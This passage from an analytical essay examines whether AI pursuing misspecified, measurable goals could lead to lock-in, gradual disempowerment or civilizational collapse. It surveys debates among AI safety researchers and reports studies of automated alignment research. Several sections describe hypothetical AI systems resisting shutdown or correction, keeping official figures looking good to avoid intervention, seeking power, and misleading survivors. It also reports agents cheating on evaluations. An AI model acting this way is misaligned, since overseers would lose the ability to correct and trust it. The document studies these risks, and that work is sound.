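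Grue_Slinky also asked why people should worry more about hard-to-measure goals than about machine learning's other weaknesses, such as its need for large amounts of data or its difficulty with cause and effect. The reply was that better technology will probably fix the other weaknesses first. Another reason to single out measurement is that a system with a bad measure can appear to do its job very well, whereas one that lacks data usually does its job visibly badly.

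AI could also make harm easier to see. The AI researcher Richard Ngo argues that governments know little about many important parts of the economy and could use machine learning to track far more of it. In the coastal region, if someone thought to collect it, a monthly count of houses with insurance, a mortgage and a recent repair would show the decline at very little cost.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, similarly expects people to use AI to improve their own reasoning, so he somewhat expects society to solve the problem in Part I by default. Christiano answers this kind of argument by saying that automated systems benefit from the same advances, so people may understand more than before and still lose influence relative to the machines. In his 2021 story, people have superb AI tutors, but the automated world changes much faster than they can learn. This is a good reply if the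 danger is disempowerment. It is less convincing about collapse, because the townspeople don't need to keep up with the machines in general to see that half the street has no insurance.

### Tracing the cause

Everyone in the town might agree that things were getting worse and still disagree about why. The insurer could truthfully say that it follows the solvency rules, the bank that it can't lend against uninsured houses, and the supplier that it can't keep a depot open without customers.

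Testing the causes one at a time could mislead an investigator. Suppose an owner needs insurance, a loan and building materials to repair a house, and all three become unavailable. Restoring only one of them would not allow the repair, so the investigator might conclude that none of them matters. A long delay between cause and effect makes the causes even harder to identify. The link between smoking and lung cancer took a long time to establish, partly because the disease appears decades after the first cigarette and many smokers never get it.

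Clarke worries that machine learning will make failures harder to trace, because investigators can question the people in an institution, as they did with CompStat, but can't easily find out why a model did something. In a comment, Shah objected that it is much easier to look inside a model than inside a human brain, so replacing individual employees with AI should not make much difference, though replacing a whole institution with a single system might. Another commenter answered that even one replacement can matter. A newspaper editor can explain why a story is on the front page, but it is much harder to find out why Facebook's algorithm showed a user a particular post.

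Shah replied in 2020 that society would probably train AI systems to communicate in ordinary language and behave in roughly human ways, which would give investigators something to read. Today's language models do largely communicate in ordinary language. But a written explanation is useful only if it gives the system's real reason for a decision. It also covers only one system's decision, and in the coastal region the harm comes from how several reasonable decisions combine.

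Oversight can also fail during a crisis, when people most need it. *AI x-risk, approximately ordered by embarrassment* gives three reasons: the shock may break the oversight system, the people in charge may be busy with the emergency, and a team that can handle the usual number of problems may not cope when many occur at once. After a storm, a regulator with ten investigators would probably have them investigate insurers that had stopped paying claims rather than review five years of lending decisions.

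### Agreeing on a remedy

Clarke's essay describes five mechanisms by which the world in Part I could lead to lock-in, a bad state that people can't get out of. Three of these mechanisms delay agreement even after some people understand the problem.

The first is that organisations have short-term incentives to keep using the systems. Clarke's example is a police chief who realises that the department's crime-prediction software is biased. If the chief stops using it, reported crime or costs may rise, and either could damage the chief's career. The chief would be better off if every department gave up the software together, but nobody can arrange that alone. Shah questioned the example, because it isn't obvious that a city should prefer more crime and human bias to less crime and algorithmic bias. Clarke accepted this, but added that the comparison should include the risk that using the software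 now makes such systems harder to remove later, when they are more powerful.

Regulatory capture is another obstacle. People who profit from a system can spend money defending it, and they may influence the officials who are supposed to control it. Clarke notes that Facebook spent $17 million lobbying the US government in 2019, while regulators were trying to introduce new rules after the problems of the 2016 election.

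The third mechanism is ambiguity about whether things are going badly. In Christiano's story people really do get richer for a while, so someone who says all is well can cite plenty of figures, while someone who disagrees may have only a vague feeling that life could be better. When people honestly disagree about how serious a problem is, it is harder for them to share the burden of solving it.

Ngo doubts that competitive pressures are strong enough to prevent a response to a catastrophe. The largest technology companies can afford to give up some profit because they have hundreds of billions of dollars in reserve. Governments already regulate banks, hospitals and schools heavily to prevent much smaller harms than the ones Christiano describes. Ngo also expects unprecedented harm to produce unprecedented support for stopping it. Christiano replied that he was not predicting fiercer competition.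 He expected organisations that pursue measurable goals to gradually control more of the world's resources, because AI is more useful for pursuing those goals.

Ngo's argument is the more convincing one once people recognise the harm, as the history of financial regulation suggests. It applies less to harm that nobody has yet noticed or traced to its cause, since voters can't demand rules against it.

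If the damage comes too fast, the first serious warning may be the disaster itself, and if it comes too slowly, people may get used to it. Clarke is very uncertain which is worse but leans towards faster change, because institutions move slowly even when they are alarmed. One suggestion in the essay is to publish clear predictions of what early warnings would look like, so that people recognise them when they come.

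### Being able to act

The fourth of Clarke's mechanisms is dependence. Suppose researchers found that using electricity would eventually make the future worse. People would probably try to modify the grid, and some would try to discredit the research, but hardly anyone would switch the power off, because that would cause an immediate disaster. Deskilling makes dependence harder to reverse. If AI systems did most of the work of doctors and lawyers, society would probably close most medical and law schools to save money, and after a generation few people could take the work back.

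Replacing a harmful system can become too expensive to justify while people are still discussing it. Suppose, for illustration, that a system does $1 billion of harm a year. Replacing it costs $3 billion today, but the cost rises by $2 billion a year as more organisations come to rely on it. A government that looks four years ahead would replace the system now, because doing so would prevent $4 billion of harm. A year later it would not, because replacement would cost $5 billion and still prevent only $4 billion of harm.

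*AI x-risk, approximately ordered by embarrassment* likewise compares removing AI from such an economy to ending the use of fossil fuels or turning off the internet. But a complete shutdown is an unusually disruptive remedy, and dependence on AI is dangerous mainly when people can't adjust the systems they depend on. In the coastal region, the insurer could keep its system and change the target, or a public insurer could insure the abandoned streets.

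Clarke's last mechanism, opposition from the AI systems themselves, would take away people's ability to notice and correct the failures. In its milder form, the systems keep the official figures looking so good that people see less and less reason to intervene. In its stronger form, they actively resist, because a system that is switched off or redirected will score worse on its present objective. Christiano's story about subverted sensors is an extreme case. Clarke thinks that systems with small, time-limited tasks would interfere only in small ways, while systems that plan broadly and over long periods could work against reform itself.

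In a summary of the essay, Shah wrote that he expected lock-in mainly because of dependence and opposition, and less because of the other three mechanisms. This seems right for lock-in, since short-term incentives and lobbying can delay a reform for decades without making it impossible.

### Three precedents

Clarke looks for the same mechanisms in history. The table shows which of them the essay finds in each case.

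| Mechanism | Climate change | Farming replaces foraging | Colonisation of New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term incentives | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regulatory capture | Yes | | |
| Genuine ambiguity | Yes | | Yes |
| Dependence | | Yes | |
| Opposition | | | Yes |

The climate case shows how long a delay can last. Scientists did not reach a consensus that human emissions were contributing to climate change until the 1990s. Five oil companies spent €251 million on lobbying the European Union between 2010 and the time Clarke was writing. Some of the damage is irreversible for physical reasons, not because anyone depends on it or defends it.

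Early farming may have made life worse for most people through epidemics, hard labour and a poorer diet, although researchers disagree about the evidence from ancient skeletons. Farming communities still grew larger than their neighbours and displaced them. Later generations could not return to foraging, because it would no longer feed so many people and they had probably lost some of the skills.

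Clarke considers New Zealand the closest parallel. Māori tribes sold land to the British in exchange for guns and metal tools. Each tribe had good reason to trade, since tribes without guns suffered terribly in the Musket Wars, and at first trade made the Māori richer. About 540 chiefs signed the Māori version of the Treaty of Waitangi, knowing that it would bring more settlers. In 1848, the British bought more than 30% of the country for about 225,000 New Zealand dollars in today's money. Once established, the British broke agreements, confiscated land and waged war, and by 1872 they had a great deal of control over the country's future.

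These cases show that people can make a series of individually sensible choices and end up unable to reverse the result. They are weaker evidence about collapse. Farming supported more people than foraging did, and in New Zealand the opposition came from settlers who wanted the land, not from a badly chosen measure. Clarke also picked cases where the mechanisms operated, and suggests that others look for cases where they didn't. The ozone layer is probably one. In 1987, governments agreed to limit the chemicals that were destroying it, although companies were making money from them. But scientists had traced the harm to a small group of chemicals, and manufacturers could develop substitutes, so the negotiators had a much easier problem than the coastal town would have.

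### Whether lasting failure requires power-seeking AI

In an overview of AI risks, the researcher Neel Nanda treated "you get what you measure" as a separate danger from AI that seeks power. A commenter disagreed, arguing that relying heavily on AI is not a lasting problem as long as people can still find and fix its faults. YouTube's recommendation system, for example, originally maximised clicks, and the company later changed it to learn from human feedback, which was far easier than banning social media would have been. The commenter concluded that none of Clarke's mechanisms would plausibly cause a permanent catastrophe unless the AI sought power. Christiano agreed that power-seeking was the main way the problem would become permanent.

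Ngo had come to much the same conclusion by a different argument. Some of the behaviour in Part I, such as extorting people for months without being punished or suppressing surveys that would reveal police failures, requires long-term planning and a broad understanding of people. A system with those abilities should also be able to follow a vague instruction like "make the city safer", so developers would not have to give it a crude measure. A system that deceived them anyway would be an ordinary misaligned agent.

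Christiano replied that he had never meant the systems to be narrow. He argued that they may understand the world very well, but developers choose among them by trial and error and so can select only for measurable results. A system that learned to pursue a measurable goal over 100 days might then pursue a similar goal over 10,000 days. Ngo later noted that he had misread the essay and no longer fully endorsed that part of his criticism. The exchange did not settle whether training on measurable results teaches a capable system to pursue the measure or what people meant by it.

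The commenter's argument is persuasive about permanent loss of control, and it means Part I is a poor example of an existential catastrophe without power-seeking. However, a collapse does not have to be permanent, so it could still happen if people corrected the failures too late.

For example, suppose the town's ability to rebuild falls by 5% a year, and that a storm would ruin the town once this ability is below half its original level. The town reaches that point after

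ln 0.5 / ln 0.95 ≈ 13.5 years

No system in this example resists correction or seeks power, but people can still act too late. If they take six years to notice the decline, three to trace its cause, four to agree on a remedy and two to carry it out, they finish after 15 years, which is too late. If they notice it in three years, they finish in 12 and save the town. If the ability falls by 10% a year, they have only about 6.6 years for all four steps.

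The fourth premise is therefore easier to defend for a single town than for a civilization. Towns decline at different times, and after the first few are ruined, people in the others should notice the damage sooner. People would miss the deadline everywhere only if the damage were nearly simultaneous or if they learned nothing from the early cases.

### AI systems as a check on one another

Powerful AI systems might correct some of the failures themselves. One reader expected influential systems to police one another because they have the most to lose, and compared them to national leaders. If every leader in the world launched a coup on the same day, society might never recover, but this is unlikely because the leaders have no way to coordinate it.

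Another reader replied that a wave of such takeovers doesn't need much coordination. In China's warlord era, for example, many military commanders seized power in their own regions once central authority weakened. Influence-seeking systems might also prefer a catastrophe if they expected humans to take back control otherwise. The first reader thought the outcome would depend on how much power each system had. Systems as powerful as today's companies would struggle to cause a catastrophe if they were opposed, while systems as powerful as countries could do it fairly easily.

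All of this assumes systems that seek influence for themselves. A system that pursues just its assigned target would police others only when their behaviour affected that target. The insurer's system would probably catch a builder who inflated repair bills, but it would have no reason to object when the bank stopped lending. Mutual policing should therefore work better against fraud and theft than against externalities. This makes the scenario Christiano briefly describes, in which AI systems steal everywhere, somewhat less likely than the quiet decline of the coastal town.

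### Letting AI do the repairs

Shulman doubted that a decline would last long, because people would either use fairly well-aligned AI systems to fix the others or lose nearly all control. He allowed for one mixed outcome, in which AI takes over some countries before the others solve alignment, and the two kinds of state coexist.

A reader objected to the hopeful half of this prediction because a partly misaligned system asked to solve alignment may produce something that only looks like a solution. The plan works best if people can check the answers, but if they can check such difficult work, supervising AI would have been fairly easy in the first place. Christiano also thought people might start too late and not invest heavily until five or ten years before progress became extremely fast. Two studies from August 2026 test parts of the plan, one on making repairs and the other on judging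 research.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents try to reduce ten known faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and revealing private information. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and checked the model's scores on three to five public tests of the fault. Another test, hidden from the agents, measured whether the improvement was real. Any method that significantly reduced the model's general abilities was disqualified.

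The agents succeeded with all ten faults, and in every case their top method also improved the score on the hidden test. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further trials still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents also beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers on all seven faults that the humans proposed ideas for. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that for deception the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one, compared with 20% for the humans. But the humans could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

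In a more ambitious trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised that model's score on a simulated safety audit to 65%. The released version, after Anthropic's full training, scored 72%. This is close to what Shulman had in mind, which was one AI improving the alignment of a stronger one.

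When the study's agents optimised a single test, the improvement did not carry over to others, so the main experiment used several. Every winning method passed the check on general abilities, but the models' scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each drop was within the margin of error, and the check could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Even a careful repair can therefore damage something the researchers measure only roughly. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning the same method in the hope of a better score by chance, but none of these attempts became a reported result.

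Chen and colleagues acknowledge that agents have nothing to optimise when there is no test for a fault. They also expect that some faults will appear only in tasks that take days, and that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability.

Where no test exists, somebody has to judge which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI could do this. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for safety research and asked experienced researchers to score them from 1 to 5. For the comparison, the team kept 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and were given with confidence. Anthropic's Fable 5, the best model tested, chose the higher-scored proposal in 60% of pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for human experts.

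The gap is less certain than it looks. Each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points, and almost all the scores were statistically hard to distinguish from guessing. The human figure is an estimate of how often the preferred proposal would win if different researchers scored the two proposals. Another researcher had scored both proposals in only 50 pairs, where agreement was 83%. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. One reader of *TASTE* also objected that the experts had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that the models had used little computation and could not search the web.

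The experts also found the task hard. Before they discussed the proposals in pairs, their preferences agreed with other researchers' only 53% of the time, and agreement reached 77% only after Baig and colleagues removed the closer and less confident cases. Shulman's plan depends on choosing the right repairs, and this evidence suggests that neither people nor AI can do that very reliably from written proposals. *Can we safely automate alignment research* suggests using automated researchers on the measurable part of the problem, including experiments on better ways to evaluate research. This could work if good evaluation methods are easier to test than the research they evaluate.

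Both studies are about faults in a model or research into such faults, so they offer little help to the coastal town, where the insurer's system already does what the insurer wants. AI could still help the town by searching insurance, lending and building records for signs of decline and working out which decisions had caused it. The council would then know what was wrong years sooner, but it would still need the power to make insurers cover houses they have good financial reasons to avoid.

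## When widespread damage becomes collapse

Suppose the council fails, a storm ruins the town, and the same thing happens along the rest of the coast. Many people would lose their homes and savings, but most could move inland, where shops, hospitals and courts still worked. The fifth premise is that the damage is so much worse than this that a whole civilization loses the functions that keep its population alive and organised. This premise is the hardest to test, because no worldwide industrial civilization has ever collapsed.

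### What counts as collapse

In 1988, the anthropologist Joseph Tainter proposed the best-known definition of collapse, a "rapid, significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity" (as quoted in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Collapse*). A complex society usually has social classes, specialised occupations, a central authority and rules that regulate behaviour (Roman, *Theories and Models*, 2023).

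Tainter's definition of collapse requires the lost level of complexity to have been "established". In the passage that Synthetic Zero's *Joseph Tainter on 'Collapse'* (2021) quotes, this means the society must have been at that level, or developing towards it, for more than one or two generations. Suppose companies handed most of their work to AI over fifteen years, then lost the systems and went back to working roughly as they do now. This would be painful, but the lost complexity would arguably be too new for it to count as collapse. A collapse would require a fall well below today's level, which might happen if few people still knew how to do the old jobs.

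The requirement that a collapse be "rapid" causes more trouble. *How Civilizations Fall* notes that Tainter allowed "no more than a few decades", although many of his own examples took centuries. A hundred-year decline under misspecified goals would not count as a collapse by that limit, even if people were starving by the end, and its slowness seems a poor reason to exclude it.

A deeper objection to defining collapse as a loss of complexity is that such a loss isn't always bad. In *What is societal collapse and why does it matter?*, Steel, Giang and Mintz-Woo point out that the break-up of the colonial empires in the mid-20th century would count as collapse under such definitions, though most people would celebrate it. They instead define collapse as a hard-to-reverse loss of the collective capacity to meet most people's basic needs, including at least water, food and security.

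Scholars agree that the divine kings lost most of their power at the end of the classic Maya period, between 900 and 1000 CE, but disagree about whether Maya society collapsed. Steel and colleagues think the answer depends on why the population fell. If people died of hunger, disease and war, it was probably a collapse, but if they moved away in search of something better, they were adapting.

In a 2019 article, Luke Kemp, who studies existential risk at Cambridge, defines collapse as a rapid and enduring loss of population, identity and socio-economic complexity. In the opening of his later book, he calls a failed government a state collapse and the Great Depression an economic collapse. He uses "societal collapse" only when all of a society's systems of power crumble together, quickly and for a long time.

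Capacity to meet basic needs is the most useful test for the AI scenario because it measures what happens to people, regardless of whether the machines around them become more or less complex.

### Three test cases

In a rich society that people no longer control, AI systems might run the ministries and the large companies, everyone might receive a comfortable income, and elections might change nothing important. Such a society would be more complex than ours and its people would have enough to eat, so it would not have collapsed under any of these definitions, although whether it had kept its identity is debatable. Its people would be disempowered, which may be as bad as collapse in the long run, but an argument about broken supply chains gives no reason to expect disempowerment.

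A decade-long depression is harder to classify. American output fell by about a quarter between 1929 and 1933, and about a quarter of workers were unemployed. Life expectancy still rose over those four years, and output had recovered to its 1929 level by 1936. A much longer depression could still fall short of collapse if most people had food, water and safety. The greater danger may be political. The Depression helped the Nazis gain power in Germany, and the war that followed destroyed far more than the slump had.

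The last case is a year without working payments, power or food logistics. People have coped for months without some of these. In 1970, an industrial dispute closed Ireland's main banks for about six months, but people kept paying one another by cheque, and shopkeepers and publicans judged whose cheques were good. Hurricane Maria cut off power to nearly all of Puerto Rico in 2017, and the last households waited about eleven months to get it back. Roughly 3,000 more people died than usual, out of a population of about 3.3 million. The island did not collapse, partly because ships kept bringing food, fuel and generators from outside.

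Nobody can improvise a food supply for a large city. Shops typically hold enough for several days, and without power most cities would soon lack clean water too. If a whole country went without food deliveries, power and clean water for a year, with no outside help, a large part of the population would die or flee, and restoring power afterwards would not undo that.

| Case | Loss of complexity | Loss of population, identity and complexity | Loss of capacity to meet basic needs |
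|---|---|---|---|
| Rich society that people don't steer | No | No, though its identity is debatable | No |
| Decade-long depression | Only if institutions break up | No, an economic collapse only | Not while most people have food, water and safety |
| A year without payments, power or food logistics, and no outside help | Yes | Yes, if the losses endure | Yes |

If the coastal region's troubles spread everywhere, the most natural result would be the depression. Credit, insurance and building would shrink, and many people would become poorer, but nothing in the example stops the lorries that carry food. A defender of the fifth premise has to show how the damage spreads from lending to the systems that keep people alive. Showing that the harm would be catastrophic in the usual sense isn't enough. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025), for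 instance, defines catastrophic risk as widespread and significant harm, such as severe disruption of the global order or several million deaths, which is about one in a thousand of the world's population.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues give the most detailed account of a slow catastrophe. Their argument has six claims.

1. Economies, governments and cultures currently give people roughly what they want, but nothing guarantees that this will continue.
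2. People keep these systems in line deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems need human work and thinking.
3. If AI replaces that work, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful behaviour, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so a company with growing economic power can use it to shape regulation.
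6. If several systems drift at once, people may become unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and in the end perhaps unable to feed themselves.

The second claim is the most original. Wages make up about 60% of American output, and consumer spending about 70%. Such an economy serves ordinary people largely because they do the work and spend the money. Governments similarly need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state funded by AI profits with today's "rentier states", which get most of their revenue from oil or similar sources and can be less responsive to their citizens.

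The comparison supports only part of their argument. Citizens of Kuwait and Qatar have limited political power, but they are not hungry. Their situation resembles what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people keep their wealth but lose their share of influence. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich. AI-run companies outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and markets stop maintaining the infrastructure that only humans need.

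The relative kind may not lead to the absolute kind. If the economy grows tenfold while people's share of it falls from 100% to 20%, they have twice as much as before. They get poorer only if their share shrinks faster than the economy grows, or if the things they need become scarce. For example, if people's incomes grow by 1% a year and food prices by 5%, a household that starts out spending a tenth of its income on food will spend about a third of it after 30 years and all of it after about 59. In that case, people would have decades to notice, though a government that no longer needed them might not respond.

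The definitions of collapse differ most on absolute disempowerment. Such a society would be extremely complex, so it would not count as collapsed under Tainter's definition. But most of its people would be unable to meet their basic needs, so Steel and colleagues would presumably call it a collapse. In that sense, which is the one that matters to people, human civilization can collapse while a machine economy around it does very well.

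### Smaller harms that build up

In Kasirzadeh's main illustration of the accumulative hypothesis, society breaks down. By 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Fake videos and propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible, and surveillance has made people afraid to speak freely. Society survives all this until an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Markets crash, people riot, and small faults in the AI systems that run healthcare and communications become large ones. Governments can't coordinate because trust has collapsed, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

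This is a collapse by any of the definitions, but misspecified objectives only contributed to it, because someone planned the attack. Those objectives may help to explain why society is too weak to recover, for example if recommendation systems maximised attention and spread distrust. Without the attack, however, there might have been a long period of misery rather than a collapse.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilizations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected, and gives Covid-19 as an example of a local crisis that quickly became global. Covid supports her point that crises spread, but it is poor evidence that they last, since world output fell by about 3% in 2020 and had passed its earlier level by the end of 2021. Global connections also helped distribute vaccines.

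Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, starts from similar conditions but describes different end states. A polycrisis is a set of crises that worsen one another, so the total harm exceeds the sum of the separate harms. Bales assumes that no single group dominates the world, that change is slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI has limitless ambitions. Even under these assumptions, several harms could weaken a society's ability to deal with the rest. Inequality can cause unrest. Frequent emergencies can exhaust governments, as Covid left British hospitals with little spare capacity. Rich people with private hospitals and gated communities have less reason to fix problems outside them.

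Bales then describes three routes to existential catastrophe: extreme concentration of power, systemic loss of control, and AI takeover. The second is closest to the collapse scenario, because in it AI systems compete for narrow interests and pursue proxies such as economic output in ways that reduce well-being. But the world still functions, although people's lives are disappointing or barely tolerable. Bales mentions only in a footnote that a weakened society would be more vulnerable to a pandemic or a nuclear war. This may be the most plausible route from misspecified objectives to collapse, since the AI systems would only have to remove society's reserves, and another shock could then cause the collapse.

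Bales acknowledges that some harms could reduce others, as when a dramatic accident leads to careful regulation, and that the paper sets aside AI's benefits. The paper succeeds in its aim of showing that a polycrisis is plausible enough to study, but it can't establish how likely one is.

### Would societies slide quietly?

Jedlička objects that both Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh leave out opposition, and accuses them of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic while society merely adapts. Jedlička's paper describes several social mechanisms that could change the course of events.

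Whether widespread damage becomes collapse depends partly on how people interpret events. If customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if it was sound. People may likewise act on what they expect from AI before it arrives. Jedlička calls the result a "social singularity", a sudden social change that is caused by the expectation of very advanced AI and that might slow or stop AI development.

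Another is organised resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 partly over the use of AI. Jedlička adds that many of the workers now under threat are highly skilled and may be better at organising than earlier ones. But people who grow up with AI companions may become attached to them and defend them.

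Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union regulates markets and protects workers more than the United States does, and the Chinese government can control both the technology and what people say about it. A failure that ruins one of these societies might therefore not ruin the others.

The critique succeeds against the idea of a smooth and inevitable decline, but it is less fair to the two papers than it first appears. Kasirzadeh's story includes riots, and her diagram of accumulating risk zigzags to allow for local recoveries. Kulveit and colleagues argue that automated police and armies would make revolution much harder, since human soldiers can refuse orders. But that answer works only late in the process, because today's soldiers are human. People who object early would not face that obstacle, and Jedlička is right that neither paper takes this early period seriously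 enough.

More importantly for the fifth premise, resistance doesn't always reduce damage. A strike may force a company to change its system, but a civil war destroys power stations. Jedlička accepts that governments might crush a revolt and come out stronger, and that a gradual decline could continue for a long time before unrest interrupted it. More conflict makes the future less predictable, which is a reason to doubt confident forecasts of either collapse or safety.

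Differences between countries are a better reason for optimism, because a region in ruins needs help from a neighbour that still functions. Puerto Rico survived its year without power because the rest of the United States still had electricity. This protection would weaken if countries ran their grids and ports on the same few AI models, even if their laws were very different.

### Would a breakdown stop the machines?

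The best reason to doubt the premise is that AI systems run on chips in data centres, which need electricity, cooling and spare parts. If the systems damaged the economy badly enough, they would lose these supplies and stop. A data centre's backup generators usually have fuel for a few days, so a blackout across a continent would shut most of the systems down within a week. The systems would then stop causing harm, and people could start to repair the damage.

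The damage stops short of collapse only if the AI systems run short of what they need to operate before people lose the ability to recover. Suppose that essential services can recover by themselves as long as at least 40% of them still work. They can then recover if the AI systems stop once services fall to 60%, but not if the systems keep running until services fall to 20%.

Several things could keep AI systems running during a collapse. Losing the chip factories would prevent new systems from being built, but existing ones would keep working for a while. If a fifth of their chips failed each year, about half would still work after three years. Data centre operators can also sign long-term power contracts or build their own supply, which households usually can't. And an automated grid with a misspecified objective, such as selling scarce electricity to whoever paid most, could cut off a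 town's water pumps before a trading firm's servers.

Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument from history. They argue that even brutal societies depended on people and eventually collapsed if they didn't support basic human needs. AI could remove this limit by making people unnecessary. The physical objection is therefore strongest while humans still repair the power lines and run the chip factories, and it weakens once robots can do that work. But a machine economy that can maintain itself without people has not collapsed, so by then the danger is absolute disempowerment or extinction. If human and machine systems do collapse together, it should happen while the machines still depend on people, which is also when the objection is strongest.

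Relying on the machines to stop is also a problem because shutting them down can itself cause harm. A hospital whose staff have forgotten how to work without its AI system would struggle to treat patients once the system shut down. In a society that had become very dependent on AI, the harm caused by a shutdown might be larger than the harm it ended.

In *AI x-risk, approximately ordered by embarrassment*, Alex Lawsen argues that rebuilding a society that had lost all its technology would be hard, but much easier than rebuilding one full of technology that is "trying to gaslight you into thinking everything's fine". After a shock, systems trained for normal conditions may keep working skilfully towards the wrong results.

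The coastal town shows how this could happen without deception. After the storm, the insurer's system pays its remaining customers promptly, and the supplier's system sends them all the available timber because they are certain to pay. The bank's system repossesses damaged houses whose owners have stopped paying. Each system does its job well, but together they take builders and materials away from the half of the town that most needs them. Without these systems, the residents might have shared the timber.

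Lawsen's argument and the physical objection can't both apply fully to the same place at the same time. AI systems can mislead survivors only where there is still electricity, and survivors there also have some industry and more to rebuild with. The worst case is probably partial damage, in which enough data centres survive for AI systems to allocate food and fuel badly over a large area, while the people there lack the ability or knowledge to overrule them. How likely this is depends mostly on whether officials keep the authority and practical means to ration supplies by hand.

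### How societies have recovered

History offers many large shocks to compare. The older figures below are historians' estimates and could be wrong by a wide margin.

| Shock | Loss | Return to the earlier level |
|---|---|---|
| Decline of the city of Rome | From about a million people to perhaps 30,000 in the early Middle Ages | 1930s |
| Black Death in England, from 1348 | Nearly half the population | 17th century |
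| Atomic bombing of Hiroshima, 1945 | Roughly 140,000 dead by the end of the year, out of about 350,000 people | Late 1950s |
| Break-up of the Soviet economy, Russia, 1990–1998 | About 40% of output | About 2007 |

Russia's output took about 17 years to recover. Male life expectancy fell by about six years between 1990 and 1994, so the harm to people was much greater than in the American Depression. But the state survived, and most people could still get food. This is probably roughly how bad things can get in an industrial country without a collapse.

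Hiroshima recovered quickly for a city hit by an atomic bomb, but it had the rest of Japan to draw on. Rome, by contrast, had lost the empire that supplied its grain. According to the Brewminate version of Kemp's 2019 article, Chinese and Egyptian civilizations recovered or transformed themselves, while the Maya cities remained in ruins.

England's experience is the most relevant to the argument about machines. A population that loses half its people and then grows by 0.5% a year needs about 139 years to recover. England took about twice as long, largely because the plague kept coming back. Recovering from a shock is much easier when its cause goes away, which is Lawsen's point in another form. Losing nearly half the population was a catastrophe, but English government, law and farming continued throughout, and the survivors never lost the capacity to feed themselves. The real wages of ordinary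 labourers roughly doubled over the following century because workers were scarce.

Kemp argues in *Goliath's Curse* that past collapses often turned out better for the general population than for the richest 1%. There are obvious exceptions. CSER's *Civilisational collapse has a bright past* (2019) quotes an Egyptian account from 2120 BCE of all Upper Egypt dying of hunger, though such texts may well exaggerate.

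Kemp expects a modern global collapse to be longer and worse than earlier ones. Farming is one good reason to think so. Most people in medieval England worked on the land and could carry on when their king's authority failed. In rich countries today, only a few percent of people farm, and they depend on fuel, fertiliser and machine parts from far away. However, survivors would have an enormous stock of metal, tools and books, and would know that vaccines and electricity are possible. These facts don't settle how long recovery would take, but the historical record makes permanent collapse less plausible than a long one, unless something keeps preventing people from rebuilding.

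### From collapse to extinction

Extinction would take more than collapse, because people live in many places and depend on modern systems to very different degrees. If a disaster killed 99.9% of the roughly eight billion people alive, about eight million would remain, which is within the range of estimates for the world's population before farming. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore insist that anyone arguing that humanity would die out must explain why every group of survivors would fail to adapt. Later help might save even a population too small or scattered to last on its own.

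How long a collapse lasts is a separate question from whether people can recover from it. A collapse may last for centuries and still be reversible. To show that it is permanent, one would need a reason why recovery will stay impossible, not just evidence that it has not happened yet.

The same paper gives a simple way to keep these claims apart. For any permanent outcome that follows a catastrophe,

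P(outcome after catastrophe) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q)

where Q is the probability of avoiding that outcome if the catastrophe happens. Each outcome has its own Q. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the chance of a civilization-wide catastrophe is 2%. If humanity then has a 99% chance of avoiding extinction and an 80% chance of eventually rebuilding, the risk of extinction by this route is 0.02%, and the risk of permanently failing to rebuild is 0.4%. Disempowerment without any catastrophe needs a separate estimate.

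Lawsen counts a disaster that kills at least 90% of the world's people as an existential catastrophe, partly because the survivors would be more exposed to other dangers and partly because the world they rebuilt would be more likely to be much worse than ours than much better. If exactly 90% died, about 800 million people would survive, so predicting a disaster on this scale requires different evidence from predicting extinction.

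Ordinary misspecified objectives are unlikely to turn collapse into extinction. A lending system can pursue its objective without affecting a remote fishing village that has never borrowed money, and it stops running when its data centre does. Extinction would require a cause that reaches everyone and continues after the economy has collapsed. Critch's self-maintaining factories, which use up the resources people need, would be such a cause, and a war with biological weapons might be another.

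Survivors' chances also depend on preparation, which doesn't require correcting any AI system's goals. Food reserves, paper records, and engineers who can run a water system by hand would all raise Q, whether the systems failed because they pursued the wrong goals or because they lost power.

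## Misaligned machines or failed coordination

Preventing a collapse requires knowing its cause, though food reserves and paper records would help survivors whatever the cause. If AI systems pursue the wrong objectives, engineers should give them better ones. If the systems do what their owners want and the owners are trapped in a race, building systems that follow their owners' wishes more closely may only speed up the race. Christiano and Critch argued about this in 2021, in the comments under their stories.

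### Processes that don't depend on who carries them out

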